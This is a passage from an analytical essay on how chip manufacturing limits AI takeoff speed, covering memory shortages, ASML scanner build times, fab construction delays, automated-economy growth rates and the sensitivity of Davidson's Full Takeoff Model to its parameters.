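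An informal forecast from 2025 has a similar shape. The forecaster estimated that AI chips used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity. He or she expected the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year and computing power per unit of area 1.35-fold, so that total computing power produced would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Once AI had absorbed the capacity it could take from other uses, the two factors were expected to fall to about 1.3 and 1.2, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. The long-run production factor of 1.3 is slightly above Davidson's 1.25, but the forecaster expected much faster growth at first.

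Epoch AI's data contain some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips. So the trend doesn't yet show whether AI is running out of manufacturing capacity to take over from other uses.

### The memory shortage

The clearest sign of displacement in 2026 is in memory. AI chips need large amounts of fast DRAM, and The Next Web reports that the resulting shortage is raising the prices of consumer electronics.

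Memory makers are responding by buying more machines. ASML expects its system sales for memory to rise by 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic chips such as processors, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Makers of both kinds of chip want EUV scanners. A scanner that goes to a DRAM maker in 2026 can't print processors at TSMC, so the number of advanced logic wafers may grow more slowly than the total number of scanners.

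A single growth rate for "chips" hides shortages of individual components. AI systems need processors and memory in roughly fixed proportions, at least until designers find a way to use less of one. If processor output rose by 50% in a year and memory for AI by only 25%, companies could complete only about 25% more systems of the same design. AI that raised TSMC's processor yields would then add little computing power until SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produced enough memory to match.

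But a shortage also shifts effort to where it is most valuable. If memory limits AI systems, a one-time yield gain of 10% at a DRAM fab could be worth more than the same gain at a processor fab. Memory makers also report some of the most extensive uses of AI in production. The hardware feedback loop could therefore have a larger effect during a memory shortage than its average contribution to fab output suggests.

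### What AI could shorten without robots

Building a fab takes a good deal of desk work as well as physical work such as pouring concrete and connecting pipes. Engineers design the building and its gas, water and power systems, lawyers and officials handle permits, and planners schedule thousands of deliveries. After the machines arrive, engineers work out why one doesn't match the same model in an older fab. AI could help with all of this desk work while people did the physical work.

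A hypothetical schedule shows how much time this might save. If design and permits take 9 months, construction takes 18, and installing and qualifying the machines takes 12, the total is 39 months.

| What AI does | Total time | Growth rate if fabs double in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 months | 21% |
| Halves design and permits | 34.5 months | 24% |
| Also cuts installation and qualification by a third | 30.5 months | 27% |
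| Also helps people build a third faster, in 13.5 months | 26 months | 32% |

The last row assumes that better planning could cut construction time by a quarter, which is optimistic but not absurd given the difference in construction times between Taiwan and Arizona. Even then, the growth rate stays within Davidson's range, and it would reach 32% only if scanners and optics became available just as quickly.

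ASML's recent experience suggests that some of these delays are easier to cut than they look. ASML used to take about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV scanner, from the start of work in the clean room to shipping. In July 2026, finance chief Roger Dassen said the company was aiming for 15 to 16 weeks. If each workspace holds one machine at a time, the shorter build time would raise a workspace's yearly output by around 40%, from about 2.4 machines to 3.4, without new buildings. That would be enough for the whole increase planned for 2027, if suppliers could deliver enough parts.

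Dassen attributed the improvement to less testing, a reorganisation of clean-room space and work with suppliers to remove bottlenecks. He did not mention AI, though it could plausibly help reduce testing, for example by using data from earlier machines to identify tests that never find a fault. Because ASML expects to make this large improvement without AI, faster scanner shipments would be weak evidence that AI is speeding up production.

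As part of the reorganisation, ASML is also converting clean-room space from research and development to production, a trade-off that takeoff models leave out. The Full Takeoff Model has separate equations for research equipment and for growth in chip output, so a company can have more of both. At ASML, research and production compete for the same rooms, so strong demand for today's scanners could slow the development of the next ones, even while research budgets rise.

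There is similarly little sign that AI has sped up fab construction. TSMC brought forward production at its second Arizona fab by some months at most, at a time of record spending and heavy pressure on suppliers. Its digital system for testing tool layouts before installation is still exploratory. Over the next few years, AI could probably add more output through existing fabs than through new ones, by keeping scanners running, designing scanner upgrades and reducing wafer losses. These gains don't require waiting for new ASML machines, but they run out once the existing machines are working close to their limits.

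### How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

If robots could also do the physical work, labour would stop being a limit, and growth would depend on how quickly machines and buildings could produce more machines and buildings. A recent input-output model of the American economy estimates this rate using data on how much each industry buys from every other, such as the steel, electricity and machinery used to make more machinery. It keeps today's production techniques and replaces only the workers, with robots and AI at their estimated cost.

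Once the economy had shifted towards making capital goods, it could grow by about 53% a year, continuously compounded. Running all equipment around the clock would raise this to 71%, doubling the economy about once a year. Both rates are well above Davidson's 22% for chips, but today's economy couldn't start at either rate because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery.

The model uses electricity and other utilities as its measure of the economy, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. If consumption stays at its present level, utilities take 4.3 years to double at normal operating hours, or 2.4 years running around the clock. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Later doublings of utilities come much faster than the first. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to build, the first doubling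 takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most, since people still need most of them and a house contains little that a factory can use.

A simpler version shows why the starting size matters less than one might expect. Investors divert a share s of today's output, each year, into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If that sector grows at rate g, and producing a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, its output matches the rest of the economy's after:

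time = ln(1 + g × k ÷ s) ÷ g

The doubling takes about five years with 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital. Investing just 0.1% lengthens this to only about twelve years, because the sector's own growth soon outweighs what it receives from outside.

For chips, the weak point is construction time. The model's estimates allow for average lags of up to about half a year, on the grounds that the best large industrial projects today take about six months and robots could work day and night. A fab takes two to three years, and Zeiss's new building took four. If new capital starts producing only after a delay of T years, a growth rate that would be G without any delay falls to the value of g that satisfies:

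g = G × e^(−g × T)

The exponential term appears because the capital that arrives in any year is what the industry ordered T years earlier, when it was smaller. With G at 71%, this effect is large.

| Delay before new capital produces | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 1.0 years |
| Half a year | 54% | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 35% | 2.0 years |
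| 4 years | 26% | 2.7 years |

So an industry of robots that built everything as slowly as people now build optics factories would grow at 26% a year, barely faster than Davidson's estimate for human workers facing unlimited demand. Applying one delay to all capital exaggerates the slowdown, since much of a fab's equipment takes far less time to build. But the table suggests that robots would speed up chip production mainly by shortening construction, rather than by being cheap or numerous.

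The input-output model can't show how likely that is for chips. Its 71 economic sectors are too broad to separate EUV mirrors from other precision products, and a shortage of one specialised part can hold up an otherwise finished machine. The model also assumes technology never improves, although AI able to run a whole economy would surely find faster ways to make mirrors and scanners.

Davidson and colleagues consider how far such improvements might eventually go. They note that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in about a day under ideal conditions, and take this as evidence that physics allows computing hardware to reproduce itself within days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that flexible chips might take longer to make. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that fabs must always take years, but it can't be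 used to estimate how long the first generation of automated fabs would take, because those would still depend on scanners ordered from ASML.

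## What changes when the assumptions change

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses assumptions about research returns, equipment and delays to forecast how fast chips will improve. The forecast stays close to the historical pace for years, then departs from it very quickly. The table gives the median doubling times that Open Philanthropy published from 10,000 runs of the model.

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP/$ | Software | World output |
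|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Davidson takes each median separately, so a row doesn't describe any single run. He also thinks the model shows world output growing too fast, because it leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

Five years before full automation, FLOP/$ in the model still grows slightly more slowly than it did for GPUs from 2006 to 2022. If the model is right, an ordinary pace of hardware progress today is therefore no evidence against full automation in five years. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years before full automation, and TSMC takes at least that long to build a fab.

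### What a doubling in 0.3 years would require

A doubling time of 0.3 years is about 110 days. At that rate, FLOP/$ would rise tenfold in a year.

If chips improved tenfold in a year, researchers would have chips more than twice as good by the time a fab finished a 2-nanometre wafer, which typically takes 120 days. Higher yield could supply at most one such doubling for a large chip that starts at a 45% yield. TSMC's planned move from its N2 node to A14 takes about three years and offers 1.32 to 1.38 times as much arithmetic per wafer. A tenfold gain in one year would take seven or eight such moves, with no rise in wafer prices.

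Chip design would have to keep supplying nearly all of the improvement while the manufacturing process stayed much the same. The 0.3-year figure is more plausible as a rate of invention than as the rate at which factories produce better chips.

### A calculation with other values

A smaller calculation makes it easier to see what each assumption does. With Davidson's r of 5.2 and cumulative research input growing 5.4% a year, FLOP/$ grows 28% a year and doubles in about 2.5 years. Suppose AI then multiplies the thinking in hardware research by ten overnight, while equipment stays the same. If this raises yearly research input by a factor m, then at first:

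doubling time = 0.693 ÷ (r × 0.054 × m)

The factor m depends on the equipment share α and the substitution parameter ρ. With α at 0.3 and ρ at −0.5, m is (0.3 + 0.7 × 10^(−0.5))^(−2), or 3.7, and the doubling time falls to 0.7 years.

| r | α | ρ | Rise in yearly research input (m) | Doubling time at first | Doubling time five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0.3 | Near 0 | 5.0× | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
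| 5.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.7× | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 5.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.9× | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.9× | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |

Like the 0.6, the 2.5 is illustrative, not an estimate. It stands for returns that have fallen by about half. The last column assumes that all research inputs grow by the usual 5.4% a year after the jump.

With both of the less favourable values, chips improve slightly more slowly than they did before AI. AI still helps, since the doubling time without it would be 5.1 years. The doubling time also depends on why r is low. If r is 2.5 only because the relevant research has really been growing at 11% a year, the historical trend is still 28% and the tenfold jump in thinking gives a doubling time of 1.3 years instead of 2.7.

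The speed-up fades because the new research soon makes up a large part of the cumulative total. After five years, it makes little difference whether ρ was near 0 or −0.5. The acceleration can last only if the amount of thinking keeps multiplying, which the feedback loop is supposed to achieve.

Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. With α at 0.3, this implies a ρ of about −0.26 and an initial doubling time of 0.6 years, which is towards the fast end of the table.

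The 0.3-year doubling would require yearly research input to rise about eightfold. In the same equation, with an equipment share (α) of 0.3 and ρ at −0.5, that takes about 200 times as much thinking, which is plausible for AI that can do all cognitive work. With α at 0.6, even unlimited thinking raises research input only 2.8-fold, so the laboratories would also need about three times as much equipment, which toolmakers would have to supply.

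### From a better chip to more computing power

These doubling times describe the best chips researchers know how to make. Someone still has to manufacture them and add them to the chips already in use.

According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If this continued and every new chip included the first improvement from AI, the improved chips would supply half of all AI computing power seven months after they went on sale. That would be 19 months after the invention with Davidson's one-year adoption delay, or 43 months with a three-year delay, which is closer to the wait for a new fab.

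Growth might slow to about 1.65-fold a year once AI chips can't take more wafers from other products. The improved chips would then make up half of the stock after 29 months with the one-year delay and 53 months with the three-year delay. Both estimates are somewhat optimistic because manufacturers don't switch all their production to a new chip at once. Retiring old chips, however, would shorten both times.

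The next table shows estimates of how much the tenfold jump in thinking would increase the world's AI computing power. The estimates use r = 5.2, α = 0.3 and ρ = −0.5, with the stock otherwise growing 1.65-fold a year and no chips retired.

| Years after the jump in thinking | No delay | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 2 | 1.8× | 1.2× | 1.0× |
| 3 | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.0× |
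| 5 | 7.1× | 4.7× | 1.8× |

With a one-year delay, ten times as much thinking adds only about 20% to the world's AI computing power after two years. With α at 0.6, it adds 6%. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every seven months, the 20% would become almost 40%, because recent chips would make up more of the total. By the fifth year, the gain is large unless improvements have to wait for new fabs.

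### Which assumptions matter most in the full model

In a sensitivity analysis, Davidson varies one parameter at a time from a conservative to an aggressive value. The two with the largest effect on takeoff speed are the computing work needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the effective FLOP gap, which is how much less computing work would be enough for AI that can do 20% of those tasks. The penalty for doing research in parallel and the return on software research have the next largest effects.

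The other three on his list are how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy, how much the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when it runs. Some of these affect hardware research too, but none is specific to it. He doesn't list the return on hardware research, the equipment share or the adoption delay.

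A rough calculation suggests that takeoff would take only about half a year longer if computing stopped getting cheaper. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about 1.3 factors of ten a year during takeoff. Better algorithms supply 0.8 of that, higher spending 0.3 and cheaper computing 0.2. At that pace, crossing a gap of 3.5 factors of ten takes 2.7 years. It would take 2.9 years if cheaper computing contributed only 0.1, as it did in the previous decade, and 3.2 years if it contributed nothing.

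Six months is small compared with the model's other uncertainties, since takeoff lasts anywhere from 0.8 to 12.5 years in the middle 80% of simulations. But the calculation leaves out the indirect effect that software researchers can run fewer experiments when they have less computing power.

The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the sensitivity analysis as "superficial". A review of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objects that changing one parameter while the rest stay at their default values can be misleading, and recommends testing parameters in pairs. For example, when software improves quickly, a poor return on hardware research causes little delay. If software research also had a poor return, the same change to the hardware parameter could matter a great deal, and testing one parameter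 at a time would miss this.

### The dispute over parallel research

The penalty for parallel research, λ, has received more criticism than any manufacturing assumption. Davidson's default is about 0.7, which means ten times as many researchers count as about five times as much research effort. One critic argued for a much harsher penalty, citing estimates of λ from 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning research. On the model's best-guess settings, this change moved the date when AI could automate all cognitive tasks from 2040 to 2045. Someone else lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1 and found a delay of two years on the aggressive settings and three years on their own preferred settings.

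The critic blamed duplicated work at competing companies and in rival countries, and investors who fund projects they don't understand. Others replied that much of this is normal in research, so it doesn't explain why AI's penalty would be unusually harsh. A better objection is that AI need not have the same effect as adding researchers. If it automates coding and lets each person finish a project in half the time, nobody has to divide the work into more parallel pieces.

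In the calculation above, λ matters about as much as equipment does. One example has ten times the thinking, α of 0.3 and ρ of −0.5, with r adjusted so that the ordinary trend is still 28% a year.

| λ | Doubling time at first |
|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.7 years |
| 0.7 | 0.9 years |
| 0.1 | 2.1 years |

With λ at 0.1, ten times as much thinking barely improves on the historical 2.5 years. That is hard to believe for chip design, where AI systems can share work and check much of it in software.

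It is more plausible for process research, but a modeller has to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. If extra engineers achieve little because they are all waiting for the same wafers, α and ρ already include that loss. Only duplicated ideas and poor coordination justify a further penalty.

### Bottlenecks in the 2026 innovation network

Hardware research matters much more in the innovation network that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues published in 2026. They find that growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much milder for hardware.

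This makes the result sensitive to r. In the two-sector version, if the same share of tasks is automated in software and hardware research, growth is explosive when that share exceeds 1 ÷ (r_S + r_H). With a software return of 1.2 and Davidson's hardware return of 5.2, the threshold is 16%. It rises to 27% if the hardware return is 2.5, and to 45% if the hardware return is 1, which is roughly the return that TSMC's plans for A14 suggest for the manufacturing process alone. Davidson and colleagues note that if the share is only just above the threshold, growth could take many decades to become extreme.

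Neither the 13% figure nor the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years accounts for bottlenecks. Both assume that plentiful AI labour can keep making up for whatever is scarce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" restrain such explosive growth. As AI labour becomes abundant, the tasks that AI can't do increasingly limit output, and the extra growth trails off.

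Davidson and colleagues' answer is fast automation, and the Full Takeoff Model indicates how strong its effect could be. With ρ at −0.5, automating half of all research tasks can speed up research at most eightfold, however many AI systems work on the automated tasks. Automating three quarters raises the limit to 64-fold, because people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones and fewer scarce tasks are left to hold back the rest.

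Rapid automation works well against bottlenecks in software and much of chip design, where people do the tasks at a desk. It works less well in process research, because robots could take over the technicians' work in a fab, but lithography scanners would remain scarce.

Automation can't entirely remove manufacturing delays. A reviewer of Davidson's work points out that growth can approach infinite speed only if the time between inventing something and using it approaches zero, which is possible for software but not for manufacturing wafers.

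### A software surge lasting months

A surge in AI capability driven by software is the forecast that depends least on fabs. Davidson thinks AI would probably take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to greatly surpassing them. His main reason is that AI would increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, when software was already doubling about once a year.

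*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a software-only model in which AI progress speeds up AI research by increasing both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research done with each unit of compute.

Even a large acceleration in hardware research would add little in that time. Six months after the tenfold jump in thinking, with r at 5.2, α at 0.3, ρ at −0.5 and no adoption delay, the world would have about 5% more AI computing power than otherwise. With a one-year adoption delay, it would have no extra computing power by then. Replacing these values with the most pessimistic ones would hardly change the forecast.

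Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list diminishing returns and shortages of computing power and data among the limits on software progress. Over a few months, AI companies could ease a shortage of computing power only with chips from existing production or chips diverted from other uses.

Davidson's second reason to expect a short gap is growth in physical computing power. He thinks earlier AI systems could be improving chip designs and raising fab output years before AI matches professionals at everything. Long manufacturing delays weaken this reason considerably, and he accepts that AI might reach that level before earlier systems have had much effect on hardware. His forecast of less than a year would then have to depend almost entirely on software.

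### Growth after software slows

Manufacturing matters much more if software gains slow down while AI can still do most research. Further growth then depends on better chips and more of them.

Suppose the number of chips made each year grows at Davidson's rate of 22%, AI again multiplies thinking in hardware research by ten, and ρ is −0.5. The table shows how long it takes for a year's chip production to supply ten times as much computing power as at the start.

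| r | α | No delay | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 5.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 years | 5.3 years | 5.7 years | 6.5 years |

The assumptions about manufacturing change the answer here by years. The delay matters most when research is productive, because more good designs are then waiting to be manufactured. Building fabs faster helps more if research has poor returns. When the growth in the number of chips rises from 22% to 40% a year, the top of Davidson's range, the time in the last row falls from 5.1 years to 3.6, while the time in the first row falls only from 2.0 years to 1.7.

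The table assumes a one-time jump in the amount of thinking, so it leaves out the feedback that arises when better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers. That feedback could make growth much faster over a decade, especially if robots also learned to build and run fabs. Whether it does depends on the return to process research, how many experiments AI can avoid, and how quickly the industry can add scanners.
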